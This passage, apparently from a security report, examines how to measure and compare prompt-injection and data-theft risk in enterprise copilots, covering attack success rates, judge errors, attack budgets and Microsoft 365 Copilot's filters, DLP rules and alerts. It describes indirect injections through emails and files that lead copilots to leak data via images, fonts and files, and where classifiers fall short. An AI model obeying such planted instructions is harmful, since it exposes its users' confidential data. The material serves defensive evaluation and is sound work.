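| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, are the most informative because the tests changed one condition at a time. On the graphical interface, safeguards cut an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

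The results also show that repeated attempts are not independent. If every attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach 78.6% after eight attempts, but it took 200. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing almost indefinitely in others. CAISI's repeated hijacking attempts showed a similar pattern. A company therefore cannot calculate the success rate for a hundred attempts from the rate for one.

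The later Claude figures are much lower. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. The second result shows that Opus 5 is not immune. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind.

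In the same report's Gray Swan results, Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Fable 5 scored 2.8%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, these two are the same model with different levels of safeguards, as with earlier models of this class. The additional safeguards in Fable 5.1 restrict dangerous work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable 5 had similar safeguards, it is unsurprising that they made no visible difference to prompt injection. Buyers should ask which risks a model's "additional safeguards" cover.

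Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the Fable 5 card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If the rate is a share of attempts, attacks succeeded an average of 0.8 times per scenario. Those successes could all come from a few weak scenarios or be spread over most of them, which would make a big difference to a defender.

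Attack success rates must be reported with the type of attack, because the same model can have very different rates for different types. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks, a rate about 75 times as high. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. Only the indirect rates apply to an outsider who plants text in an email, so a sales presentation that quoted 0.05% as a copilot's resistance to data theft would be badly wrong. TechRepublic also notes that the percentages are not probabilities of a breach in a live product.

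None of these figures separates data theft from other kinds of prompt injection. They also predate newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its change log that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies equally well to injection tests.

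### What a deployed copilot adds

None of these experiments tested a company's own copilot with its real search, filters, permissions and settings. Some omissions make the measured success rates higher than an outside attacker could expect against such a copilot, and others make them lower.

Retrieval is the clearest example of how experiments can overstate the success rate. In the competition, the planted text was already in the conversation. Rall and colleagues sent the assistant straight to their page, and Chen and colleagues' examples have the user ask for recent emails. A real copilot has to choose a few items from perhaps years of mail and documents. If it retrieves the planted email for one question in ten, the chance that a typical question leads to a theft falls to about a tenth of the laboratory figure. The reduction is smaller if the attacker, like EchoLeak's finders, writes an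 email that matches many questions.

The lack of filters also raises the measured rates. Rall and colleagues used none, and Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their usual filters. Microsoft 365 Copilot has both an injection classifier and a link filter, but it is hard to say how much they would lower the rates. In the one comparison with safeguards on and off, for Claude Opus 4.6, the safeguards prevented about a quarter of the successes after 200 attempts, but that was a different product with different safeguards.

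Participants in the competition also knew more than an outsider would, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is fair with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but the results are not an upper bound on data theft from a copilot, because other omissions lower the measured success rates.

A persistent attacker could succeed more often than the attacks in these experiments did. The competition gave the model a single turn, Rall and colleagues ran each attack once, and Chen and colleagues replayed fixed attacks without adapting them to the new target. A real attacker can send a second email and change what it says. The concealment rule lowers the competition's rates further, for the reason given above.

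The experiments also gave the attacker fewer ways to get data out than real copilots do. In Rall and colleagues' test, data could leave only through a web request by the assistant. Real copilots have leaked data through images, fonts and files that ordinary software loaded afterwards. A model that refuses to send a secret to a strange address may still put it in a link or image address that looks harmless, and a test without a browser will not detect the leak. But a product may block routes that the experiments left open. For example, Microsoft's approval step for outgoing email would have interrupted some of the thefts in Chen and colleagues' simulations if the employee had read the message before approving it.

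The experiments usually placed the secret where the assistant could find it. In a company with well-managed permissions, a hijacked copilot may be unable to reach anything the attacker wants, in which case the laboratory rate is too high. Careless sharing does not necessarily make an attack more likely to succeed, but it makes each successful attack more damaging.

Administrator settings usually reduce the risk, because most of the relevant ones remove web search, a connected service, or access to labelled files. The experiments had no such restrictions, so a company that applies them should expect lower attack success rates. A company that has connected many outside services to its copilot should not expect lower rates, since each service may bring in more untrusted text and provide another way for data to leave.

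A rough calculation for the engineering firm shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose its copilot's model follows 5% of the planted instructions it reads, about the competition's rate for tool-using assistants, and that the data always gets out when it does. Suppose also that the search retrieves the planted email for half of the relevant questions and that the vendor's filter stops 80% of those emails. One email would then have a 0.5% chance of causing a theft (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2), a tenth of the laboratory rate. But if the attacker sent 100 different emails, each with the same independent chance, the chance of at least one theft would be about 39%.

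The second figure is probably too high for an attacker who sends 100 versions of one idea, because a filter that catches the first is likely to catch the rest. It may be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure. For a better estimate, the firm would have to measure the retrieval rate and the filter's performance in its own tenant, since it cannot infer either from a published success rate for the model.

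## When two failure rates can be compared

The engineering firm may be unable to calculate its own risk from published rates, and it may also be unable to tell from them which of two copilots is safer if the vendors counted successes differently. Suppose one vendor reports an attack success rate of 2% for single attempts, and another reports 30% for goals reached within 18 attempts. The two products could be equally resistant, because 18 independent attempts with a 2% chance each succeed at least once about 30% of the time.

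In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. Their examples come from jailbreaking, but the reasoning applies equally to data theft. All six researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a copilot and might welcome doubts about rankings. Readers can still check most of the argument, because it rests on definitions and arithmetic.

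### The argument

An attack success rate is an estimate. If 65% of the patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one, those percentages describe the patients in the trial. Calling the new drug better is a claim about future patients. Similarly, a tester who receives data in 6 of 200 runs knows what happened in those runs and uses the 3% to estimate how the copilot would behave in others.

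The quantity that a failure rate estimates depends on the threat model. In the paper, a threat model has three parts: a criterion for success, the range of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack. Together they fix the attack success probability, α (alpha), the true chance that an attack on a randomly chosen goal succeeds. For a copilot, the criterion might be that data reaches an outside server, the goals might be to obtain contract prices, pay records and passwords, and the conditions might allow a stranger to send one email. Changing any of these can change α even if the copilot stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends red-team tests against the charge that they are close to worthless, but agrees that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone.

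Two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that mean the same thing, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Two-year survival on one drug, for example, is not comparable with three-year survival on another. Security researchers can easily make this kind of comparison by mistake because they use similar names for different quantities. Among 86 papers on threats to AI agents, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found one rate that counts planted text entering an assistant's memory, whether or not the assistant acts on it, and another that counts a success if any of several prompts works. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a test of web-browsing assistants in which attacks diverted them in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. A vendor that counts diversions and one that counts completed thefts could therefore publish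 very different rates for the same assistant.

Each rate must also accurately measure what it is supposed to measure, which the paper calls measurement validity. A test can fail this requirement by using the wrong goals. In a large study of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules. They reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in the category of political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not have broken it in two, and the other seven were borderline. The high rate was therefore poor evidence that the models broke the rules. A copilot test would have the same fault if some of its planted "secrets" were facts the outsider was entitled to know.

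People can meaningfully compare two rates that meet both conditions. The claim that many published comparisons fail is harder to assess, because Chouldechova and colleagues examine a few well-known studies in depth and do not count the failures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant counts. Of 76 red-team papers, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge model. A comparison may still be correct when the definition is missing, but readers cannot check it.

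### How the attack budget changes a rate

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 3%, this gives 26% for 10 attempts and 95% for 100. A tester can therefore report a failure rate of 3%, 26% or 95% for the same copilot by allowing 1, 10 or 100 attempts.

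Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, an early open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one called GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. For each harmful request, their method collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG refined the wording of its attack over 500 steps but got only one response to the final version. The study therefore compared a best-of-392 rate with a single-try rate. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time.

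The models in this case are long out of date, so the case is useful only for its arithmetic, not as evidence of how well a current copilot resists attack. It does not show that GCG was the better method either. To find out which method was better, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on the best of 392 of the 500 versions it tried.

They also tested how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes the answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated tries.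 In a copilot test, the equivalent check is to repeat the employee's request as many times without the planted email as with it.

As with Claude Opus 4.6, the formula overstates the effect of repetition when some goals are much harder than others. The Decoder reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. With p at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after 10 and 99% after 100. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by giving each goal its own chance of success. In that model, the overall rate after many attempts depends mainly on how many goals have a chance close to zero.

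The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Suppose copilot A has a 3% chance of leaking on each attempt for every goal, while copilot B has a 10% chance on each attempt for four goals in ten and never leaks for the rest. With one attempt per goal, A's failure rate is 3% and B's is 4%. With 100 attempts per goal, A's rate is 95% and B's is 40%. A buyer worried about a single malicious email would slightly prefer A, while a buyer facing a persistent attacker would strongly prefer B. Both rates should therefore be based on the same number of attempts, and that number should match the attacker the buyer has in mind.

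### How the judge changes a rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues express the combined effect as

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

E(ASR) is the attack success rate the test will report on average, and α is the true rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes the judge recognises. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks the judge counts as successes. So TPR·α is the share of all attacks that succeed and are recognised by the judge, and FPR·(1 − α) is the share that are false alarms.

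In the paper's example, half the attacks against each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the successes against the first system and counts 16% of the failures as successes, while for the second system those rates are 90% and 30%. The judge then undercounts successes against the first system and overcounts them against the second.

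Real judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%.

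Wan and colleagues isolated this effect by giving eight judges identical responses from two old Llama models under attack. By their human labels, the attack success rate was 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One automated judge's rates were 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another's were 3.5% and 7.7%. The first judge missed most of the harmful Llama 3 answers, largely fake news and fake reviews. The second flagged many refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point, but a judge that counts refusals as successful attacks is clearly wrong.

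False alarms matter most when leaks are rare. Suppose a copilot leaks in 2% of runs, and the judge catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 3% of safe runs. The measured leak rate will be 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98, or about 4.8%. That is more than twice the true rate, and about three in five of the reported leaks are false alarms. With the same judge, a rival that leaks in 1% of runs would score 3.9%. A buyer would see only a small difference between the two copilots, although the first leaks twice as often.

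If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction: subtract the FPR from the measured rate, then divide by the TPR minus the FPR. Here that gives (4.84 − 3) ÷ (95 − 3), which recovers the true 2%. But small errors in the FPR change the result a lot. If the testers believed the FPR was 2%, they would get 3.1%, and if they believed it was 4%, they would get 0.9%. To estimate a 3% FPR to within one percentage point, they would have to check about 1,100 safe runs by hand. *Catching One in Five* (2026) adds that no correction can help when an insensitive judge flags nothing, because a score of zero then provides almost no information about the true rate.

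Exfiltration tests produce almost no false alarms when the secret is a canary and the tester detects leaks from a log on their own server, because nothing else is likely to send that string. The tests can still miss leaks, and they may miss more from one product than another. Suppose two copilots each leak in 2% of runs. The first leaks through images that load at once, while half of the second's leaks occur through files that a server processes minutes later. A tester who stops watching when the chat ends will record 2% for the first and 1% for the second.

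An imperfect judge can still rank two products correctly. If its TPR and FPR are the same for both products, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, the product with the higher true failure rate will also have the higher measured rate on average, although the size of the gap will be wrong. Testers should therefore check the judge's TPR and FPR on each product separately instead of quoting one overall accuracy figure.

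### What has to match between two copilots

For copilots, a comparison of leak rates can go wrong in several ways besides the choice of judge.

| What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Object tested | One rate is for a bare model, the other for a product with its filters on |
| Tenant settings | One copilot can search the web and the other cannot |
| Permissions | The victim can open the target contract in only one of the tenants |
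| Test date | One test came before a security fix and the other after it |
| Attacks | One product faced a fixed set, the other a team that adapted its attacks |
| Attack budget | One attacker had a single attempt per goal, the other had 100 |
| Unit counted | One rate counts attempts, another goals, another whole systems |

A vendor can change a copilot overnight, so the test date matters. Microsoft closed the route used by ReLeak's image attack between 10 and 20 November 2026, so tests of the attack on those two dates would have measured different versions of the product.

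Settings and permissions need some judgement. If the engineering firm would switch web search off in one copilot and leave it on in the other, it should test them that way. The result compares the two deployments, which is what the firm needs, but it gives no evidence about which vendor's defaults are safer.

Even within one experiment, the apparent size of a gap can depend on whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. In the public competition, the share of attempts that succeeded was 17 times as high for Gemini 2.5 Pro as for Claude Opus 4.5, while the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded was about three times as high. Opus 4.5 did better on both measures. Dziemian and colleagues also could not test every model under the same conditions. They switched off extended reasoning on most models for fairness but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their reruns, one model,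 Kimi K2, was somewhat more resistant with reasoning on.

Deciding what counts as the same attack is harder. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same attack, on the ground that a comparison means nothing if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. This works well for comparing two filters on one copilot, but the same attack can be an unequal test of two products. An attack written to pass data through Microsoft's Bing may fail against Gemini Enterprise only because it wasn't written for Google's product. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about measuring toxic speech in Canada, where testers would need one definition but different procedures for English and French. It is fairer to compare two copilots by giving equally skilled teams the same time, access and knowledge, and letting them write different attacks.

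Fixed attacks can also hide a difference that adaptive ones would reveal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using the same panel of five judge models. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted. If the comparison had used only fixed disguises, all three models would have had rates near zero.

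But adaptive testing takes a lot of work per trial. Kaur points out that a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many attempts it contains, because each attempt depends on the last. Suppose five teams attack each copilot separately, and three break the first while one breaks the second. If the two copilots were equally resistant, a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time.

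Fixed attacks provide more trials, but a comparison needs many. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 attempts on each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Near-copies of an attack count for less than separate attacks. To adjust for this, Kaur divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each attack and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Rall and colleagues' set of 1,068 attacks had 12 versions of each template. If ρ were only 0.1, the set would carry about as much information as 509 unrelated attacks.

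### Three published figures

Three of the published rates for Anthropic's models look like a simple ranking, particularly because Gray Swan had a part in all of them.

| Rate | Model | Attacks | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success after 15 attempts |
| 2.0% | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success after 15 attempts |
| 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition run by Gray Swan | Single attempts that succeeded and stayed hidden from the user |

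The 5.5% and 2.0% rates are comparable because The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives them as results of the same test with the same number of attempts. They are good evidence that Opus 5 resists those attacks better, but the article does not give the number of goals. Chance could plausibly produce the gap if there were 200 goals (11 successes against 4), but would be a very unlikely explanation if there were 1,000. Both figures also describe models, so they do not show that upgrading a copilot from one model to the other would make it leak 64% less often.

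The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is not comparable with either of the other figures, because it is a share of single attempts by people of very mixed skill and leaves out harmful actions that the model revealed to the user. Ranking the three figures would therefore make the oldest model look four times as resistant as Opus 5 without good evidence. A fair comparison would require running Opus 4.5 through the same benchmark with 15 attempts.

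Opus 4.5's score of 33.6% after 10 attempts is a better candidate for comparison because it also comes from a Gray Swan benchmark. If the attacks were the same, the unequal number of attempts would not matter much, because Opus 5 did far better even though the attacker had more attempts. A difference in test conditions can leave the ranking valid when it disadvantages the product that scored better. But Gray Swan may have changed its attacks between the two tests, which would make the comparison invalid.

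Zscaler's 100% belongs on a different scale altogether, since it counts whole systems and includes failures such as biased answers.

News coverage sometimes puts figures side by side that are not comparable. A VentureBeat table lists 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5 in a row for single attempts at coding tasks. The table labels the 89% as a raw figure from before OpenAI's patches, and it lists different attack methods for the two companies. The Decoder describes the same 4.7% as a result from Gray Swan's benchmark, which may not have been a coding test. These differences make the row poor evidence that GPT-5 was the weaker model, though it may well have been.

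### What imperfect rates are still good for

A company that has to choose a copilot is justified in acting on weak evidence, but a mismatched pair of failure rates doesn't show which product is safer. If one vendor reports single attempts and the other reports best-of-100, the company should ask both for the missing details or run a small test of its own in two trial tenants. If it can do neither, it should base the choice on something else, such as which exfiltration channels each product lets an administrator block.

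A large gap between two failure rates protects against some errors but not all. Wan and colleagues also compared two attack methods, and all eight judges agreed on the better one, by margins of 58 to 91 percentage points. But the gap between 89% and 31% is also 58 points, and it came from comparing 392 responses with one.

Running a single test in the same way on every product generally ranks the products for that test, provided that the judge errs equally on each product and there are enough trials. The ranking is useful to a firm that fears exactly those attacks, but it is misleading when presented as a general ranking. A vendor may also have trained its model on a public benchmark, in which case the same procedure doesn't measure the same thing for that product as for the others.

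*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of models by attack success rate changed when the same attack arrived by another route. The study tested 13 models in a simulated office and similar settings, placing identical text either in a tool's result or in its description, which the model reads before deciding whether to use the tool. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (45%) swapped order. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool results and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%.

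Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-4.1 in the tests of tool outputs but worse in the tests of tool descriptions, so a buyer who had seen only one set of results would have chosen between them based on which set it was. An outsider who can only send email cannot edit a tool's description, so the ranking for tool outputs is the relevant one for that attacker. A firm that connects outside developers' tools to its copilot needs both rankings.

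A test of tool results alone understated the higher of the typical model's two rates by only 1.4 points, and much of the average error came from two models. Each model's weaker route was also fairly predictable. When Sakib and colleagues identified it from three sets of tasks, they were right about the fourth set 77% of the time. One test does not give a general ranking, but two or three well-chosen tests may come much closer.

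The same caution applies to vendors' own results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on Gray Swan's benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. A buyer who saw only the benchmark would have called Mythos 5 the safest of the three models.

The strongest reply is that a high failure rate is a warning even if it can't be compared with another. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and they exempt red-team tests that serve as an "existence proof" and don't attempt to measure. If an outside server received a contract in 40 of 100 runs, the firm has a serious problem and should block that route, whatever the rate for a rival product.

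What a high failure rate shows depends on what the testers counted. A high rate of off-topic answers is not evidence of data theft. If an attack works on nearly every copilot, a high success rate also does not show that one product is worse than its rivals. Suppose an attack extracts data from 90% of poorly defended copilots and 85% of well defended ones. A success then shows that the copilot can leak data, but it raises the odds that the copilot is poorly defended by only about 6%.

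A high failure rate is much stronger evidence that a copilot is unsafe than a low rate is that it is safe, because a low rate holds only for attacks like those tested, and an attacker can use others.

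## What vendors' built-in controls block, detect and record

The failure rate of a live copilot depends on the vendor's security controls as well as on the model. These controls prevent leaks, detect attacks so that security staff can respond, and record what the copilot did so that investigators can reconstruct it. A control may do one of these jobs well and contribute nothing to the others. If a filter removes an outside image from an answer without raising an alert, no data leaves, but security staff never learn that someone tried to take it. An audit log may list every file that a hijacked copilot opened but do nothing to stop those files from leaving the company.

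Microsoft also distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. It prefers deterministic defences where it can use them, but regards deterministic detection of planted instructions as an unsolved research problem. It therefore relies mostly on probabilistic methods to screen incoming text, and more on deterministic blocks to control what goes out.

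### Screening what the copilot reads

Microsoft trained its injection classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. A classifier trained this way works best on attacks that resemble earlier ones, which may be why Copilot's classifier missed the businesslike email used in the EchoLeak attack.

Spotlighting is Microsoft's method of marking outside text as untrusted. Software adds marks to the text or encodes it before the model receives it, and the model's standing instructions include a rule not to obey any commands in that text.

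In July 2026, Microsoft began previewing another check in Defender for Office 365, its email security product (Microsoft, 2026). Defender treats an email containing planted instructions as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it before Copilot can read it. The check is on by default for customers with a Plan 2 or E5 licence, and Microsoft scheduled its general release for early October. It covers only email, so it would not stop an attack like Rehberger's, which starts in a shared document.

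Shared mailboxes may be another gap. According to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), an article on a blog for Microsoft 365 administrators, Copilot can read any shared mailbox the employee can access. The article therefore advises companies to license every shared mailbox that receives outside email.

A company can also hide all outside email from Copilot. Office365ITPros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a new rule that checks the sender's domain against a list of the company's domains. If the domain isn't on the list, Copilot can't find or summarise the message, though the employee can still read it in the inbox. The rule covers old messages as well as new ones. It doesn't depend on the email's wording, so an attacker can't get around it by making the text look more innocent. If it works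 as described, it would have stopped both EchoLeak and ReLeak at the first step.

However, the rule makes Copilot less useful. If the manager at the engineering firm asks what the firm agreed with a supplier, Copilot would answer without the supplier's emails. Some companies in the same corporate group would also count as outsiders, because the rule treats only one tenant's domains as internal. The rule doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account, because emails from that account are internal. Microsoft leaves the rule off by default, and general release isn't due until late January 2027.

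Office365ITPros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets, such as executives, by grouping their accounts in an "administrative unit". But Microsoft's April 2026 documentation lists these units as unsupported for Copilot rules. An administrator who wants to protect only some accounts should test the restriction before relying on it.

### Restricting what leaves

Link and image filters check the copilot's answer for addresses outside a trusted set. They can stop a theft without recognising the planted instruction behind it, a major advantage over classifiers. After Rehberger reported an earlier leak through images, Microsoft blocked the technique and says it also looked for variants. But a filter covers only the kinds of output its designers anticipated, and researchers later got data out through fonts and files.

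The content security policy restricts only the browser's own connections, so it did not stop Teams and Bing from passing data to outsiders in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. In ReLeak's code attack, the sandbox that isolates Copilot's programs also failed.

Copilot also needs human approval before it sends an email. Microsoft calls this control very effective against data theft, but accepts that it makes the product less convenient. It depends on the employee noticing a confidential figure in a long draft, and it doesn't cover actions that happen without approval, such as a browser loading an image.

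### Sensitivity labels and DLP rules

One kind of DLP rule bars Copilot from using files or emails with a certain sensitivity label, such as "Confidential". Others inspect what the employee types. The table lists the rules for Copilot, including the one on outside email, and the main gaps in each.

| DLP rule | What it inspects | What Copilot does | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled items | The label on a file or email | Leaves the contents out of its answer | Unlabelled items, calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 |
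| Sensitive prompts | The text that the employee types | Refuses to answer | Files uploaded with the prompt, data that Copilot retrieves |
| Web search | The text that the employee types | Answers without searching the web | Files uploaded with the prompt, data that Copilot retrieves |
| Outside email | The sender's domain | Ignores the email | Internal senders, shared documents |

The rule for labelled items helps prevent theft because it keeps the data from a hijacked copilot. The two rules on typed text mainly stop employees from carelessly entering sensitive data. An indirect prompt injection doesn't trigger them, because the employee types only a harmless question.

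According to Microsoft's security documentation, Copilot "inherits" DLP policies that prevent the exfiltration of its responses, but the supported conditions cover only labels, typed text and, in the new preview, the sender's domain. None of them checks the finished answer for sensitive data or examines the address inside an image.

A company can also end up with less protection than it expects. Copilot may still list a labelled file among its sources, which reveals that the file exists. A change to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The April documentation limited the rule for labelled files to those stored in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (Microsoft, 2026) announced an extension to Office files stored anywhere, including on an employee's own computer, but Microsoft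 revised the timetable in June.

Microsoft initially sets the default policy, "Default DLP policy - Protect sensitive M365 Copilot interactions", to simulation mode, in which it logs sensitive prompts but doesn't block them. An administrator who sees the policy in a list could wrongly assume from its name that it prevents leaks.

Conversely, a rule can block data without leaving any record. When Microsoft (2025) first previewed label-based blocking for emails, it supported neither alerts nor audit records, so security staff could not have used it to find out how often the rule had stopped Copilot from using a confidential message. Later documentation lists alerts as supported.

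### The labelled emails that Copilot summarised

In early 2026 a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, tracked by Microsoft as CW1226324, let Copilot Chat use emails with confidential labels that a DLP rule should have excluded. The fault affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives a timeline of the problem. Customers first reported it on 21 January. In an advisory to administrators dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue". On 10 February Microsoft said a fix was rolling out, and it expected to complete the repair by 24 February. The wider public learned of the fault on 18 February, when the news site BleepingComputer reported the advisory.

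Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, which VentureBeat treats as the start of a four-week failure, but the fault may be older. Office365ITPros asked Microsoft to publish a report explaining whether it had always existed or had come in with a software change. Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected, but they included Britain's National Health Service.

Microsoft played down the consequences. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the user had written the emails and that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement GMX also carried, that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", but accepted that Copilot had not behaved as intended.

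The claim about access controls is consistent with what customers reported, but the one about data protection policies is much harder to accept. Although the settings may have remained intact, Copilot was summarising labelled emails that the DLP policy was meant to keep it away from.

This was a policy failure and not exfiltration, because the summaries went to employees who could already open the emails, as with the lawyer's draft at the engineering firm. Nobody has reported that this fault sent anything outside a company, whereas EchoLeak could deliver data to an attacker's server. VentureBeat nevertheless argues that the two "produced an identical outcome", since Copilot processed forbidden data both times.

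The failure still mattered for data theft because companies use labels partly to limit what an attacker can take after hijacking a copilot. An attacker who hijacked one while the fault was active could have accessed the victim's confidential sent mail. There is no evidence that this happened, but a tester who assumed the labels were working would have underestimated the possible damage.

VentureBeat reports that no security tool raised an alert. This is plausible, because the processing took place on Microsoft's servers, where a customer's own tools can't monitor it. But customers noticed the fault almost two weeks before Microsoft published an advisory, so VentureBeat is wrong to say that it came to light only because of the advisory.

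### What triggers an alert

Until October 2025, Copilot could block an injection attempt without the company's security staff hearing about it. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) acknowledges this gap and describes new alerts meant to close it. The alerts cover injections typed by users and those hidden in SharePoint files. Security staff can also search a table of Copilot activity for attempts flagged by classifiers and find the file an injection came from.

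Records of blocked attempts help most against an attacker who keeps trying. One blocked attempt may be an accident or a curious employee, but 50 from one account in an afternoon warrant follow-up. Staff can then disable the account, whereas a filter that only blocks each message would leave it active.

The table records the classifier's own verdicts, so an attack that fools the classifier is not recorded as an attack, and the alerts miss it too. The ready-made alerts also require a risky user, internet address or session. In an indirect attack, the person using Copilot is an ordinary employee, so an alert may not fire even if the classifier has flagged the file. Security staff would then have to search for the entry.

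The October 2025 alerts did not cover instructions planted in emails, the route used in EchoLeak. Defender's new email check partly fills this gap by showing quarantined messages in the same security portal, but it gives no warning about malicious emails it fails to detect.

### How to read a detection rate

Testers measure a detector by running it on a set of attacks and a set of harmless texts. The share of attacks it flags is its detection rate, and the share of harmless texts it flags is its false alarm rate. These correspond to a judge's true and false positive rates. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector that flags every message has a detection rate of 100%. Most classifiers produce a score, and the vendor chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts.

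Microsoft's accounts of Prompt Shields and the new email check don't include the rates customers would need to tell how many attacks get through or how much legitimate mail they would lose.

Even a published detection rate would describe only the attacks in the test. If a detector catches 990 of 1,000 known attacks, the 99% is an average over that collection, and an attacker does not have to pick from it at random. A classifier usually classifies the same text the same way, so an attacker who finds one email that gets through can send it to 500 employees. The detection rate for that campaign would be zero until someone reported the email and the vendor updated the classifier.

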